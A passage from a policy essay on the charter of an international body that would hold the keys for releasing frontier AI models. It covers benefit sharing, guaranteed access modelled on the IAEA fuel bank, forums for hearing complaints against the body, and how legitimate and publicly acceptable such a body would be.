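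Overseers can also keep what they learn to themselves. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records by subpoena to trace terrorist funds. The central banks that oversaw SWIFT learned of this in 2002, but considered it confidential and outside their remit. The public found out from newspapers in 2006. A charter should therefore specify what a representative may pass on to the governments in the group and when.

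### What a 10% reserve is worth

MacAskill's plan is unusual in specifying a percentage for sharing the benefits. It would reserve 10% of the project's equity for countries "in good standing", with half split equally among them and half in proportion to population. The table shows how this equity would be divided if all 193 UN members qualified, using UN population estimates for 2025.

| | Share of world population | From the equal half | From the population half | Total |
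|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 0.026% | 0.89% | 0.92% |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 0.026% | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 0.7% | 0.026% | 0.035% | 0.06% |
| Barbados | 0.003% | 0.026% | 0.0002% | 0.03% |
| All 54 African states | 18.8% | 1.40% | 0.94% | 2.34% |

If the project were worth $1 trillion, Kenya's stake would be worth about $600 million ($11 per person), India's $9 billion ($6 per person), and Barbados's $260 million (more than $900 per person). Splitting half the reserve equally is generous to very small states but makes little difference to the others.

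The reserve gives almost no influence. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the project's board, and India's 0.92% falls just short. If the nine founders and China took nothing from the reserve, India's share would rise to about 1.2%. But India would not have invested that money, so the stake may not count towards a seat. Buying 1% of a $1 trillion project would cost $10 billion, about a third of the Kenyan government's annual budget.

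It is also unclear whether the reserved equity carries votes. MacAskill's draft treaty allots votes in proportion to equity, which suggests that it does, but the draft also lists "influence over the decisions" among the benefits that members get and non-members in good standing don't. Even if the reserved equity does carry votes, countries outside the founding group could reach at most 33% of the total, just short of a blocking share.

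A two-thirds vote could also take the reserve away, because deciding whether a country is in good standing is itself a major decision. A country voted out of good standing would lose its equity, its access to the models and its AI-related trade all at once. It would be safer to write the conditions for good standing into the charter and let an independent panel judge whether a state had broken them.

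If the reserve counted towards seats and African states could pool their stakes, their combined 2.34% would earn them a seat on the board. One sentence in the treaty would be enough to allow this.

### A guaranteed supply, and the fear of a cartel

The IAEA's fuel bank shows that poorer states may distrust an offer of guaranteed supply. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the leading nuclear exporters guarantee fuel to countries that gave up enriching uranium. In 2006 six supplier countries proposed a scheme for states that didn't enrich. Many developing countries saw this as the start of a cartel, in which the suppliers would keep the technology, everyone else would have to buy from them, and states would give up a right protected by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for fuel.

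The IAEA's fuel bank started with an offer of $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit backed by the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments provided another $100 million. In November 2009, eight developing countries on the IAEA's board voted against Russia's separate plan for a uranium reserve on its own soil. A year later the board approved the fuel bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

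Several features of the proposal seem to have eased the fear, though the board's membership had also changed in between. The resolution stated that the bank would not diminish any state's right to develop its own fuel production. The IAEA would own the uranium, and customers would pay the market price for it. Voluntary contributions funded the bank, so objectors didn't have to. Some states were still unconvinced, and Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were among those that abstained.

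MacAskill's plan comes close to the bargain that those countries refused in 2004. A country in good standing gets cheap, restricted access to the models if it hasn't tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission. A key-holding body could avoid that bargain by letting any state train a model as long as the weights went under the same locks as American and Chinese ones. A rule that covers everybody's models would be easier to defend in Brasília or Pretoria than one that bars Brazil and South Africa from building any.

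A store of model weights would differ from the uranium store in several ways. A model may be out of date within a year, while uranium keeps for decades, so the guarantee would have to cover replacements. Uranium customers already have reactors, but most countries lack the chips to run a frontier model, so the store would have to supply computing power too. The body would also need spare hardware on site so that an American export order couldn't stop repairs.

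The IAEA's fuel bank is in Kazakhstan, which has no sea coast, so the agency had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China to move fuel in and out. Two or three sites in different regions would be better than one, each in a country that had agreed by treaty not to interfere. The criteria for access could resemble the fuel bank's, with a state qualifying if it accepts inspection and has lost its normal access for reasons other than its own breach of the rules. Europe would have met these criteria in June 2026.

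The first version could cover only defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities in a country's own networks, on machines the body monitors. This would concede less than a general right to every model, and it would have met Europe's need last summer.

### Speed, secrecy and authoritarian majorities

The most common objection to including more states is that it slows everything down. MacAskill worries that the bureaucracy of an international project could let competitors overtake it. Attackers move even faster than competitors. Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told the Security Council that the median time between discovery of a security weakness and a working attack is now under 24 hours, EconoTimes reports. A 30-day notice would be far too long for a tool that repairs such weaknesses.

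But most of the notice period can overlap with the body's testing of the model. If tests take two months and notice goes out after the first month, a 30-day notice period adds no delay. Defensive uses that the board has approved in advance could skip the wait, much as urgent works do under the river convention. The objection is stronger against extra vetoes, which have no time limit.

Secrecy is a better argument for limiting how many governments oversee the authority, because each one that sees a model's test results gives intelligence services another target. MacAskill picks the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as founders partly because they already share secrets. Group representation limits the problem, since seven cleared representatives and their staff are easier to protect than 191 delegations. The representatives would not need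 the weights, or the part of a test report that explains how to make a pathogen, but what they would see is still sensitive. News that a model can break a widely used type of encryption would be valuable to a thief even without the method.

The objection about authoritarian majorities is harder to answer. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, and estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. On those figures, autocracies would get about six of the ten points in MacAskill's reserve. V-Dem classes India as an autocracy, which India's government rejects. If India counted as a democracy, autocracies would get about five points. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies because he thinks their leaders are less likely to want a dictatorship and more likely to insist on checks against one another.

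The risk that some governments would misuse a model is a good reason not to let a simple majority of states release one. No serious design would allow that, because the frontier states would refuse and a double majority rule would prevent it anyway. But the risk doesn't justify denying states notice of a release or the power to delay it, since a government can't oppress anyone by asking for 30 more days of testing. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the body's need for China as a member. If one authoritarian state may hold a veto, it is difficult to explain to Kenya or Brazil why they are too risky to hold a seventh of a minority share of the votes.

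The worry is most justified for guaranteed access. A government could use a capable model to track dissidents, and the conditions for good standing in MacAskill's draft cover training runs and attacks on members but not how a state treats its own people. Limiting guaranteed access to defensive work on monitored machines would remove most of that danger. Excluding countries by type of government would bring back the suppliers' cartel, and the excluded states could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no key-holding body can lock.

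## Hearing complaints against the body

Promises of notice, a share of the benefits and guaranteed access are worth little to a state if the board alone decides whether it has kept them. A developer whose model stays locked has the same problem. Under existing law, both would struggle to find a court to hear their complaints.

### Why most courts would turn them away

International organisations usually have immunity in national courts, under their founding treaty, an agreement with the host country or a national statute. Without immunity, a judge in the country where the body keeps its safes could order the custodians to use a key or forbid them to. But this immunity also protects the body from people with justified complaints.

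The International Court of Justice (ICJ), a UN court, hears cases only between states. The IAEA's statute refers unresolved disputes about its meaning to the ICJ, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). This works for disputes between members, but no member can sue the agency.

Under the IAEA's agreement on privileges and immunities, an unresolved difference between the agency and a member goes to the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which both sides agree to treat as decisive. The ICJ handled a dispute between the UN and Malaysia this way in 1999, under a similar treaty. But only authorised UN bodies and agencies can request an opinion. A key-holding body would have to request an opinion on a complaint against itself, and would need the General Assembly's permission to make the request.

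The US Supreme Court slightly narrowed the immunity of international organisations in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. The corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had financed a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, and local residents sued it in Washington over the pollution. The lower courts gave it the almost absolute immunity that foreign governments had in 1945, when Congress passed the relevant law, according to Midpage's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*. On 27 February 2019 the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one, and Chief Justice John Roberts held that international organisations have the same immunity as foreign governments today (Kim, 2019, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*). That immunity generally does not cover commercial activities, according to The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court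 Cites Foreign Relations 3d*.

The residents got little out of their victory. The lower courts dismissed the case again because the conduct at its centre had happened in India, not the United States, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. The same year, an American appeals court held that Interpol, the international police organisation, was immune from a suit by a man who objected to a notice about him.

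A key-holding body would be even harder to sue, because deciding whether a model is safe to release looks like regulation, whereas lending money to a power company looks like commerce. Roberts also pointed out that an organisation's charter can set a different level of immunity, so drafters can restore the immunity that *Jam* removed.

European courts have given international organisations a reason to set up their own forums for complaints. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from a suit by contract workers, partly because the workers had a reasonable alternative way to pursue their claim. In 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity from a suit over the Srebrenica massacre, even though the victims' families had no alternative. A key-holding body founded by the Security Council might be treated as leniently as the UN.

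The charter should itself set up a forum for complaints, with judges, deadlines and a budget, rather than leave that to a later decision by the board. A general promise to settle claims isn't enough. The IAEA's immunities agreement, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), obliges the agency to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private disputes, and the UN has the same duty. Yet when UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims, saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters. American courts upheld its immunity.

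### What states and companies can ask judges to review

The IAEA's safeguards agreements are the obvious precedent, because they let a state take the agency that inspects it to arbitration. *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023) describes the procedure. The state and the agency each name one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chairman. If they haven't done so within 30 days, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses. The ruling binds both the state and the agency.

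However, arbitrators can't review the finding a state would most want to challenge. East Germany's agreement, in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), allows arbitration of any dispute over interpretation or application "except a dispute with regard to a finding by the Board" that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. Actions the board takes because of such a finding are also exempt from arbitration. This exemption was the main point of debate when governments negotiated the standard text. They did not want arbitrators to weaken the board's power to judge violations.

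The board can make the finding without proving diversion if the agency cannot verify that there has been none, as VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, explains. This standard is sensible because proof would usually come too late, but it means the board's most damaging decision is the easiest to justify and cannot be appealed.

Neither the IAEA nor any state had used the arbitration clause by 2022. The agency's board had by then reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. Fisher and Mayhew conclude that arbitration would have been unavailable in all six cases. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Iran called the finding political but had no tribunal in which to challenge it.

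Fisher and Mayhew think the clause could still be useful in lesser disputes, such as a state obstructing inspectors for a long time. They also explain why nobody wants to be the first to use it. Losing would damage the agency's credibility or make the state look petulant, and a win for the state might encourage others to bring weak cases. If a key-holding body copied this clause, a state could go to arbitration over how inspectors behaved in its data centres, but probably not over the board's refusal of a key.

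The law of the sea comes closer to what the body needs. The Seabed Disputes Chamber consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg. States can bring claims there against the International Seabed Authority, and so can mining companies that have contracts with it. An applicant whom the Authority has refused a contract can also sue if it has a state's sponsorship and has met certain conditions. The chamber can award damages, and national authorities must enforce its decisions as they would those of their own highest court.

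The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids the chamber to substitute its own discretion for the Authority's or to strike down the Authority's rules. The chamber can decide whether the Authority exceeded its powers, misused them or broke a contract. A company could argue that the Authority rejected its plan in order to favour a competitor, but not that the Authority was too cautious about damage to the sea floor.

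The Seabed Disputes Chamber's only ruling appears to be a 2011 advisory opinion on the obligations of states that sponsor mining companies, so it is unclear how its judges would distinguish misuse of power from bad judgment. Almost every case against a board of rival governments would depend on that distinction.

### Secret evidence and individual complaints

Governments have worked out more about how to handle secret evidence in disputes with individuals. In October 2001, Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the UN Security Council's list of people linked to al-Qaida, and every UN member had to freeze his assets. He had no hearing and did not see the evidence. His name could come off the list only if all 15 members of the Council's sanctions committee agreed.

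Kadi sued the European Union, which had put the freeze into its own law. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled that law as it applied to him, because he had had no chance to defend himself and no effective review by a court. The EU sent him a short summary of reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court sided with him a second time. It held that one sufficiently detailed reason is enough to keep someone on the list if evidence supports it, and that judges must decide without any evidence the authorities refuse to show them. It found that some of the reasons against Kadi were too vague and the others had no adequate evidence.

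Faced with the prospect of European governments refusing to apply its sanctions, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. At first the Ombudsperson could only give the sanctions committee observations, and removing a name required the committee's unanimous agreement. Since June 2011, a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after 60 days unless all the committee's members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

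By the early 2020s the office had completed roughly 90 cases, and about two thirds had ended in removal from the list. The committee appears never to have overruled a recommendation. Kadi came off the list through this process in October 2012.

The Ombudsperson is weaker than these results suggest. The office can't compel governments to share intelligence and has had to make separate arrangements with those that are willing. Complainants don't see the secret material. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post, left in 2021 after criticising its lack of institutional independence. People on most of the Council's other sanctions lists have no Ombudsperson.

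Interpol handles far more complaints. It issues red notices asking police around the world to find and provisionally arrest someone, and some governments have used them against political opponents. Anyone can ask a seven-member commission to check Interpol's files for data about them and delete whatever breaks Interpol's rules. The commission should answer a request for access within four months and a request for deletion within nine, and its decisions bind Interpol. The police force that supplied the data can ask the commission to withhold information from the complainant, but the commission can still decide the case. The commission receives well over a thousand requests a year, and has recently found violations in roughly half the complaints it decided.

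These bodies help people whom an organisation has named, but the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which opened in 1994, helps people the Bank has harmed without naming them. Any two people who live near a project can complain that the Bank broke its own policies and that this has harmed them or is likely to. The panel's three members examine the complaint, with access to the Bank's staff and files. If the Bank's board approves a full investigation, the panel reports on whether the Bank followed its rules.

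The panel cannot stop a project or award compensation. The Bank's managers propose a remedy, and its board decides. By the mid-2020s the panel had received more than 160 complaints and fully investigated roughly a quarter of them. Its first case concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and in 1995 the Bank withdrew from the project before spending its money. This was the best result the panel could have hoped for, and it was possible because the dam had not yet been built.

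| Forum | Who may complain | What it reviews | Secret evidence | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA arbitration | The state or the agency | The safeguards agreement, except findings about possible diversion | Arbitrators set their own procedure | 30 days to name arbitrators, no deadline for a ruling | Binding ruling |
| Seabed Disputes Chamber | States, the Authority, contractors and some applicants | Legality, misuse of power and contracts, but not discretion | Judges can sit in private | No fixed deadline | Binding judgment, interim orders, damages |
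| Ombudsperson | People and groups on one sanctions list | Whether the information justifies the listing today | Sees what governments agree to share | Six to ten months for a report, then 60 days | Removal unless the committee or Council prevents it |
| Interpol's commission | Anyone who may be in the files | Whether the data follow Interpol's rules | Can rule on material the complainant doesn't see | Four or nine months | Binding deletion |
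| Inspection Panel | Two or more affected people | Whether the Bank followed its policies | Access to the Bank's files | Often more than a year | Report, with remedies left to the board |

The Ombudsperson's 60-day rule is probably the most useful precedent here for a body that holds model keys, because it gives an independent finding practical force without letting one official make the final decision. But the rule would need changes, because putting a name back on a sanctions list is easy, while locking a released model again may be impossible.

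### Who would hear complaints in the AI proposals

Most treaty drafts for AI have no court. Scher and colleagues' draft, which would ban AI training above a set size, has some of the more detailed provisions for disputes. Any member state may raise a concern about another. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If this does not settle the matter, the Executive Council hears the dispute, and can hold closed technical sessions and order its technical staff to collect more documents. When it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which in this draft include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

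The procedure is impressively fast, and Scher and colleagues explain the speed well. They want rulings to come soon enough that states will wait for them before acting alone. But the judges would at first be the United States and China, which act by consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. The council would also review whether a strike had been necessary and proportionate, although the state that ordered the strike may be a council member. The procedure covers complaints against other states but gives governments no way to complain about the council itself. The chemical weapons treaty, on which the article draws, at least encourages states to refer disputes to the ICJ, an option the proposal lacks.

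Other draft treaties provide less for hearing complaints. *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, an earlier treaty text from the same institute, lists three organs, none of them judicial. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means.

A few proposals include judges or arbitrators but give little detail about how they would work. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) call for an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) suggests that an international agency could have an adjudication body for suspected human rights violations by AI systems. National courts would deal with companies, and cases would reach the international level only when a state seemed to be breaking the rules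 or failing to protect people. Regional commissions could keep some freedom to reflect local values. That division makes sense for discrimination or surveillance, but each decision by a key-holding body would apply worldwide, and no national court could correct it.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes the widest access. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge for the conference, which is based in Beijing. The paper recommends dispute resolution and arbitration modelled on the World Trade Organization (WTO), but open to governments, companies, researchers and the public. The WTO admits only governments, and it has had no working appeals court since 2019. The recommendation does not bind the Chinese government, but it does show that a group with many Chinese members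 was willing to publish it.

None of these texts covers a decision to use or withhold a key, so a drafter would have to build the procedure from older provisions. Two invented cases show where those provisions would apply. As before, the board has nine members. It needs six votes to act, and it gives the frontier states A and B a veto that counts only with written reasons about the model. The time limits below are illustrative.

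| | Case 1: a key withheld | Case 2: a harmful release |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The frontier state or the developer | Any state entitled to notice before the release, and any injured state after it |
| Interim measures | Supervised use on monitored machines, but never the key | Custodians wait for the ruling, or suspend access if the model has already gone out |
| Closed evidence | Three judges, two technical assessors and a cleared advocate | The same |
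| Time limit | 14 days to complain, 45 to rule | Complaint by day 20 of the notice period, ruling within 21 days; two years to claim for damage |
| Remedy | A new vote, without any veto that lacks support | A new vote after proper notice, or money and technical help if the damage is done |

### Case 1: a frontier state says the board wrongly withheld a key

A developer in member state A applies to release a model. Seven members vote in favour, B and one other vote against, and B's veto keeps the model locked. B's written reason is that the model helps attackers break into the control systems of power stations. A replies that the test results do not show this, and that B is protecting its own developer, whose rival model the board released in the spring.

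The developer should be able to complain even if its government doesn't want to. Governments drop good cases for diplomatic reasons, and A might trade this one for a concession on tariffs. The seabed convention gives companies a right to sue for much the same reason. The developer or its government could also complain that the board had missed a deadline for a decision, and the judges would then order a vote by a fixed date.

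While the case runs, the judges could let the developer's customers use the model on a few monitored machines that the body can lock. They should have no power to order the key itself released before the final ruling, because a ruling for B would then be worthless.

B may say that its evidence comes from intelligence it can't show to A. A panel of three judges would then read it, with two technical assessors who understand the tests. A lawyer with security clearance would argue A's side in the closed hearing, but couldn't discuss the evidence with A afterwards, even to ask whether an allegation has an innocent explanation. Britain and Canada use such special advocates in immigration cases that involve national security. The arrangement is uncomfortable, but much better than having no one argue A's side. If B won't show its evidence even to this panel, the judges should ignore it, as the EU's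 court did with the undisclosed evidence against Kadi.

If the evidence reasonably supports B's reason, the refusal stands, even if the judges would have released the model themselves. If it doesn't, B's vote no longer blocks the release, and the board has 15 days to vote again, so that anyone with new evidence can present it. The same seven votes would now be enough. If only five members had supported the release, a ruling against B would have changed nothing, because the release would still have been one vote short.

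However, if the engineers have built B's veto into the key shares, B can block enforcement of the judgment by not sending its custodian. One solution is to put the veto only in the charter, so that the key can be used without B's share. Another is to give the judges a copy of B's share that they could use only after a ruling, but B would have to trust them a great deal, and they would become targets for intelligence services.

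A third possibility relies on the fact that custodians can always refuse. The WTO lets a government that has won a case withdraw trade benefits from a loser that doesn't comply. The tribunal could similarly order custodians to refuse all applications from B's developers until B obeys the ruling. This would not hurt B if it had no applications pending, but a frontier state usually would have some. The order would also delay models that the rest of the world wants, so the judges should use it rarely.

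### Case 2: a state without developers says a release harmed it

Suppose the board releases a model in March, and in May criminals use it to find a weakness in the software that runs a small country's electricity grid. The country loses power for four days. It had received ten days' notice of the release instead of the 30 that the charter promises, and the notice left out a warning from the body's own testers.

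Suppose the country wins its case in November. The judges can order a suspension if the model runs only on chips that the body can lock. But if customers have had readable weights on ordinary machines since March, no order will recover them, so the complaint needed to come before the release.

EU procurement law provides a way to pause a decision when someone complains. When a public authority chooses the winner of a large contract, it normally has to wait at least ten days before signing. If a losing bidder complains during that time, the authority can't sign until the reviewers have ruled, at least on whether it must keep waiting. The EU adopted this rule because authorities used to sign at once, which left losing bidders with a claim for money at best.

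The 30-day notice before a release already leaves time to hear complaints. Any state entitled to the notice could complain by day 20, for example because the summary of the tests was missing or the vote had fallen short of six. Custodians could not use their key shares until the judges had ruled. One judge would dismiss complaints with no serious argument within five days, and the judges would rule on the rest within 21 days of the complaint. A complaint on day 20 would therefore delay the release until day 41 at the latest, eleven days after the notice period ends. If the states had already obtained their single 30-day extension, the case would add no delay.

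Two rules would keep the complaints process from becoming a veto. The judges would hear all complaints about a release together, so that 190 governments could not delay it by filing one after another. Defensive uses that the board had approved in advance would go ahead while the case was pending, because a hospital should not have to wait for a ruling before repairing its software.

None of this would help if the notice came too late for anyone to complain, as happened to the small country. The custodians should therefore check the date of the notice as well as the vote before using their shares. A release without full notice would then be a breach by both the custodians and the board, and the audit panel could see it in the log.

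Some harm will occur after a lawful release. The injured state would then have to show that criminals used the released model and couldn't have done the same with an older one. The body and the developer would hold most of the evidence. It seems fair to ask the state for a plausible account, supported by what it found on its own networks, and to require the body to respond with the usage logs. If the body can't produce logs that it should have kept, the judges could assume that the missing logs would have supported the state's claim.

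It is harder to decide whether the state must also prove that the body did something wrong. Under the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, a state that launches a satellite must pay for harm on the ground even if it was not at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. The rule suits model releases in one respect, because the people harmed had no part in the decision. But a falling satellite has one owner and its debris is easy to identify, while in a cyberattack a criminal uses the model to cause the damage. A developer that has to pay for all the damage criminals do with its model will probably stop applying to the body.

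One compromise would be to pay limited compensation without proof of fault, and full compensation if the board had broken its own rules. Developers should fund this through a levy on each release. If the money came from members' dues, the injured country would pay part of its own compensation, just as the states that had supported José Bustani helped pay his compensation for unlawful dismissal. The fund would still be too small for the worst cases, since a long blackout can cost billions of dollars. Immediate help from engineers, with supervised use of the model to repair the network, may help a poor country more than a cheque two years later.

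### Should judges decide security questions?

Governments will object that judges should not decide whether a model is dangerous. Judges know little about pathogens or cyberweapons, and they don't bear the consequences of a wrong ruling. Each additional person who reads a secret file may also leak it. Justice Stephen Breyer, the lone dissenter in *Jam*, argued for reading the law in light of its purpose and practical consequences, which matter even more when a lawsuit could delay an emergency suspension.

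Both frontier states have acted on this view. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled that American steel and aluminium tariffs were not justified on security grounds. The United States rejected the rulings and said that a trade panel could not review its security decisions. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal ruled against most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China, which had refused to take part, declared the award void.

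The usual reply is that judges can review how the board reached its decision without redoing the security judgment itself. They can ask whether the vote met the threshold, whether the board gave notice, whether a state with a conflict of interest voted when it shouldn't have, and whether any evidence supports the stated reason. Judges can answer these questions without knowing how much risk from a pathogen model is too much. The court in Kadi's case worked this way, without claiming to know better than the Security Council who finances terrorists.

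The reply is mostly right, but the last question is harder for a judge to answer than it looks. To decide whether the evidence supports a reason, a judge has to understand the evidence, and understanding a test report on a frontier model takes technical expertise. The closed panel therefore needs assessors, and the standard should be whether a competent board could have reached the conclusion. Experts will disagree about the most dangerous models, so the board would win nearly all of those cases under that standard.

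Reviewing only procedure and reasons also has a drawback, because judges would catch only careless abuses. A board that learns what judges look for will keep its files in order, and a state that casts a veto for commercial reasons will submit a detailed cybersecurity justification. The audit panel's record of how each state votes on its rivals' models might reveal a pattern that no single case could, and judges should be allowed to consider it when a state's reasons look weak.

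A ruling against the board also doesn't have to unlock a model. If the judges annul a refusal or stop a release before it happens, the model stays locked until the board votes again, so the worst effect of a mistaken ruling in those cases is delay. Frontier states might accept judges with only these powers more readily than judges who could order a model unlocked. The delay mostly harms the developer, because a model that is two months late may lose its customers to a competitor that never joined the scheme.

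## Checking whether people would accept its decisions

Judges can rule against a state but can rarely force it to comply. A key-holding body would depend on governments and publics accepting decisions they dislike. Political theorists have written a test of whether an institution deserves that acceptance (normative legitimacy), and survey researchers have measured whether people think similar bodies deserve it (perceived legitimacy).

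### Testing the right to decide

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard of legitimacy that people can share even if they disagree about what a just world would look like. The standard is lower than full justice, because no institution is fully just. If an institution meets it, people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. A body that holds AI model keys needs this kind of acceptance, because a developer whose model stays locked will nearly always think the decision was wrong.

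Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Requiring every state's consent would be a poor test, because many governments don't represent their people and each tyranny would get a veto. A few democracies can stay out without harming an institution's legitimacy, but Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks broad support among democracies. China's signature would therefore make a key-holding body far more effective without adding much to its right to decide. An American refusal would count against the body's legitimacy, though less so if the only reason was to release models that endangered everyone else.

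Consent also has to be reasonably voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak democracies really choose to join the World Trade Organization, because staying out would harm them so much. The same doubt applies to MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, where a country outside the scheme could lose both its access to the models and its AI-related trade. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that members could reaffirm the treaty periodically to keep their consent current. An end date on the charter would make them do so.

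The next requirement, minimal moral acceptability, is that the institution must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. A board would fail if it kept renewing model access for a government that used the model to hunt down dissidents. Refusing to release a model that could speed up drug research is a harder case. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assuming that an institution must provide something merely because it could. On their view, a refusal that leads to deaths isn't automatically a rights violation, although the board would still owe people its reasons.

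An institution has comparative benefit if it does something valuable that no feasible alternative does much better. The alternatives include national licensing, a treaty that limits training, and an agreement between the United States and China to notify each other. A key-holding body would have to show that it stops dangerous releases that these would not stop. It can't claim credit for preventing accidents inside laboratories, and its benefit would shrink quickly if developers outside the scheme published models nearly as capable.

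An institution has integrity if its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, where more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks and UN overseers did not follow the UN's own accountability procedures. They also argue that the UN Security Council's legitimacy suffers if its decision procedure prevents it from stopping atrocities, which is one of its declared goals. The same criticism would apply to a board whose vetoes regularly blocked the withdrawal of dangerous models.

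An auditor could check for favouritism in model-key decisions by testing whether applicants friendly with a veto holder win approval more often than others with similar test results. Lending data allow a similar comparison. According to the World Inequality Database (2026), about 70% of World Bank lending goes to countries aligned with the G7, a group of rich democracies, though those countries have 52% of the developing world's population. The IMF sends 67% of its loans to aligned countries with 6% of the population. The pattern doesn't appear at the United Nations, which has a more democratic structure. These figures don't prove that votes influence lending, since a few large borrowers in trouble could account for much of the IMF's total.

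The last requirement is that outsiders can contest both individual decisions and the terms of accountability, including which standards apply, who enforces them and whose interests count. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank was highly accountable for a long time, but to its biggest donors. MacAskill's nine founders are all democracies and would do well on consent, but they could have the same problem.

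Secrecy does the most damage by depriving challengers of the information they need. Buchanan and Keohane recommend a strong presumption of openness that good reasons can override. They add that an institution's reaction to questions is evidence too, just as a car buyer suspects a seller who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet. They rely on independent groups to gather facts and piece them together. This works for pollution, which anyone with the right instruments can measure, but outsiders can't measure a locked model. Unless the authority let independent laboratories run their own tests inside its secure hardware, outsiders could comment only on its public statements.

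Buchanan and Keohane weigh moral acceptability, benefit and integrity together, so an institution can fall short on one and still be legitimate if its work is valuable enough and the alternatives are bad. This seems right for a body that guards dangerous models, but the body could easily use it to excuse its failings. A charter could limit this by requiring the body to state each year which of the three it falls short on and what it is doing about it.

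### What the public thinks of vetoes

No one has asked people about a key-holding body in an experiment. The nearest study is *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022), which reports a 2019 online survey of 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. The samples came from volunteer panels and matched each country's population by age, gender and region.

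Each person chose between alternative versions of the UN that differed in nine features, including who has a veto, how countries' votes are distributed, what majority a decision needs and whom it binds. Varying all the features at once let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

*Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, reports that respondents on average did not want to abolish vetoes outright. People in China, Russia and the United States tended to support their own governments' veto power, while people in Argentina, India and Spain disliked it. Yet both groups favoured extending the veto to other major countries.

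The average depends heavily on who was in the sample. Three of the six countries surveyed have a veto, compared with five of the UN's 193 members, so a broader sample might well have been more hostile. Adding vetoes, the popular remedy, would also make things worse for a key-holding body, because on a nine-member board each extra veto sharply reduces the number of ways a release can pass. Respondents may have seen a veto as recognition for large countries without considering deadlock.

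Ghassim and colleagues' summary doesn't give a separate result for how votes should be distributed, but they found that people's preferences varied with whether their own country would gain or lose influence from a reform. This suggests that people surveyed on whether to weight votes by population or by money would partly divide along the same lines as their governments, and that averaging the answers across countries wouldn't settle the disagreement.

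More encouragingly, respondents in all six countries, including the United States, least liked the option of decisions that bind only the states that accept them. They also preferred a second chamber of directly elected members to one of national parliamentarians, and preferred either to the present system. None of the AI proposals that describe governing bodies in any detail includes anything like an elected chamber.

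In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) asked a more extreme question, whether people would support a world government. Between 2017 and 2021 they surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. Some read about a world government with no further details, and others about one that was democratic, focused on global issues such as climate change, or both. A majority rejected the version without details when each country counted equally, but not when countries were weighted by population. The more detailed versions won clear majorities, except in the United States, where no version did. Support was higher in less free countries, averaging 75% in one set of results reported in EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*.

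For an authority that holds model keys, the American result matters more than the worldwide one, because a charter that most Americans reject would probably fail in the US Senate even if most of the world liked it.

### Pooled power, procedure and results

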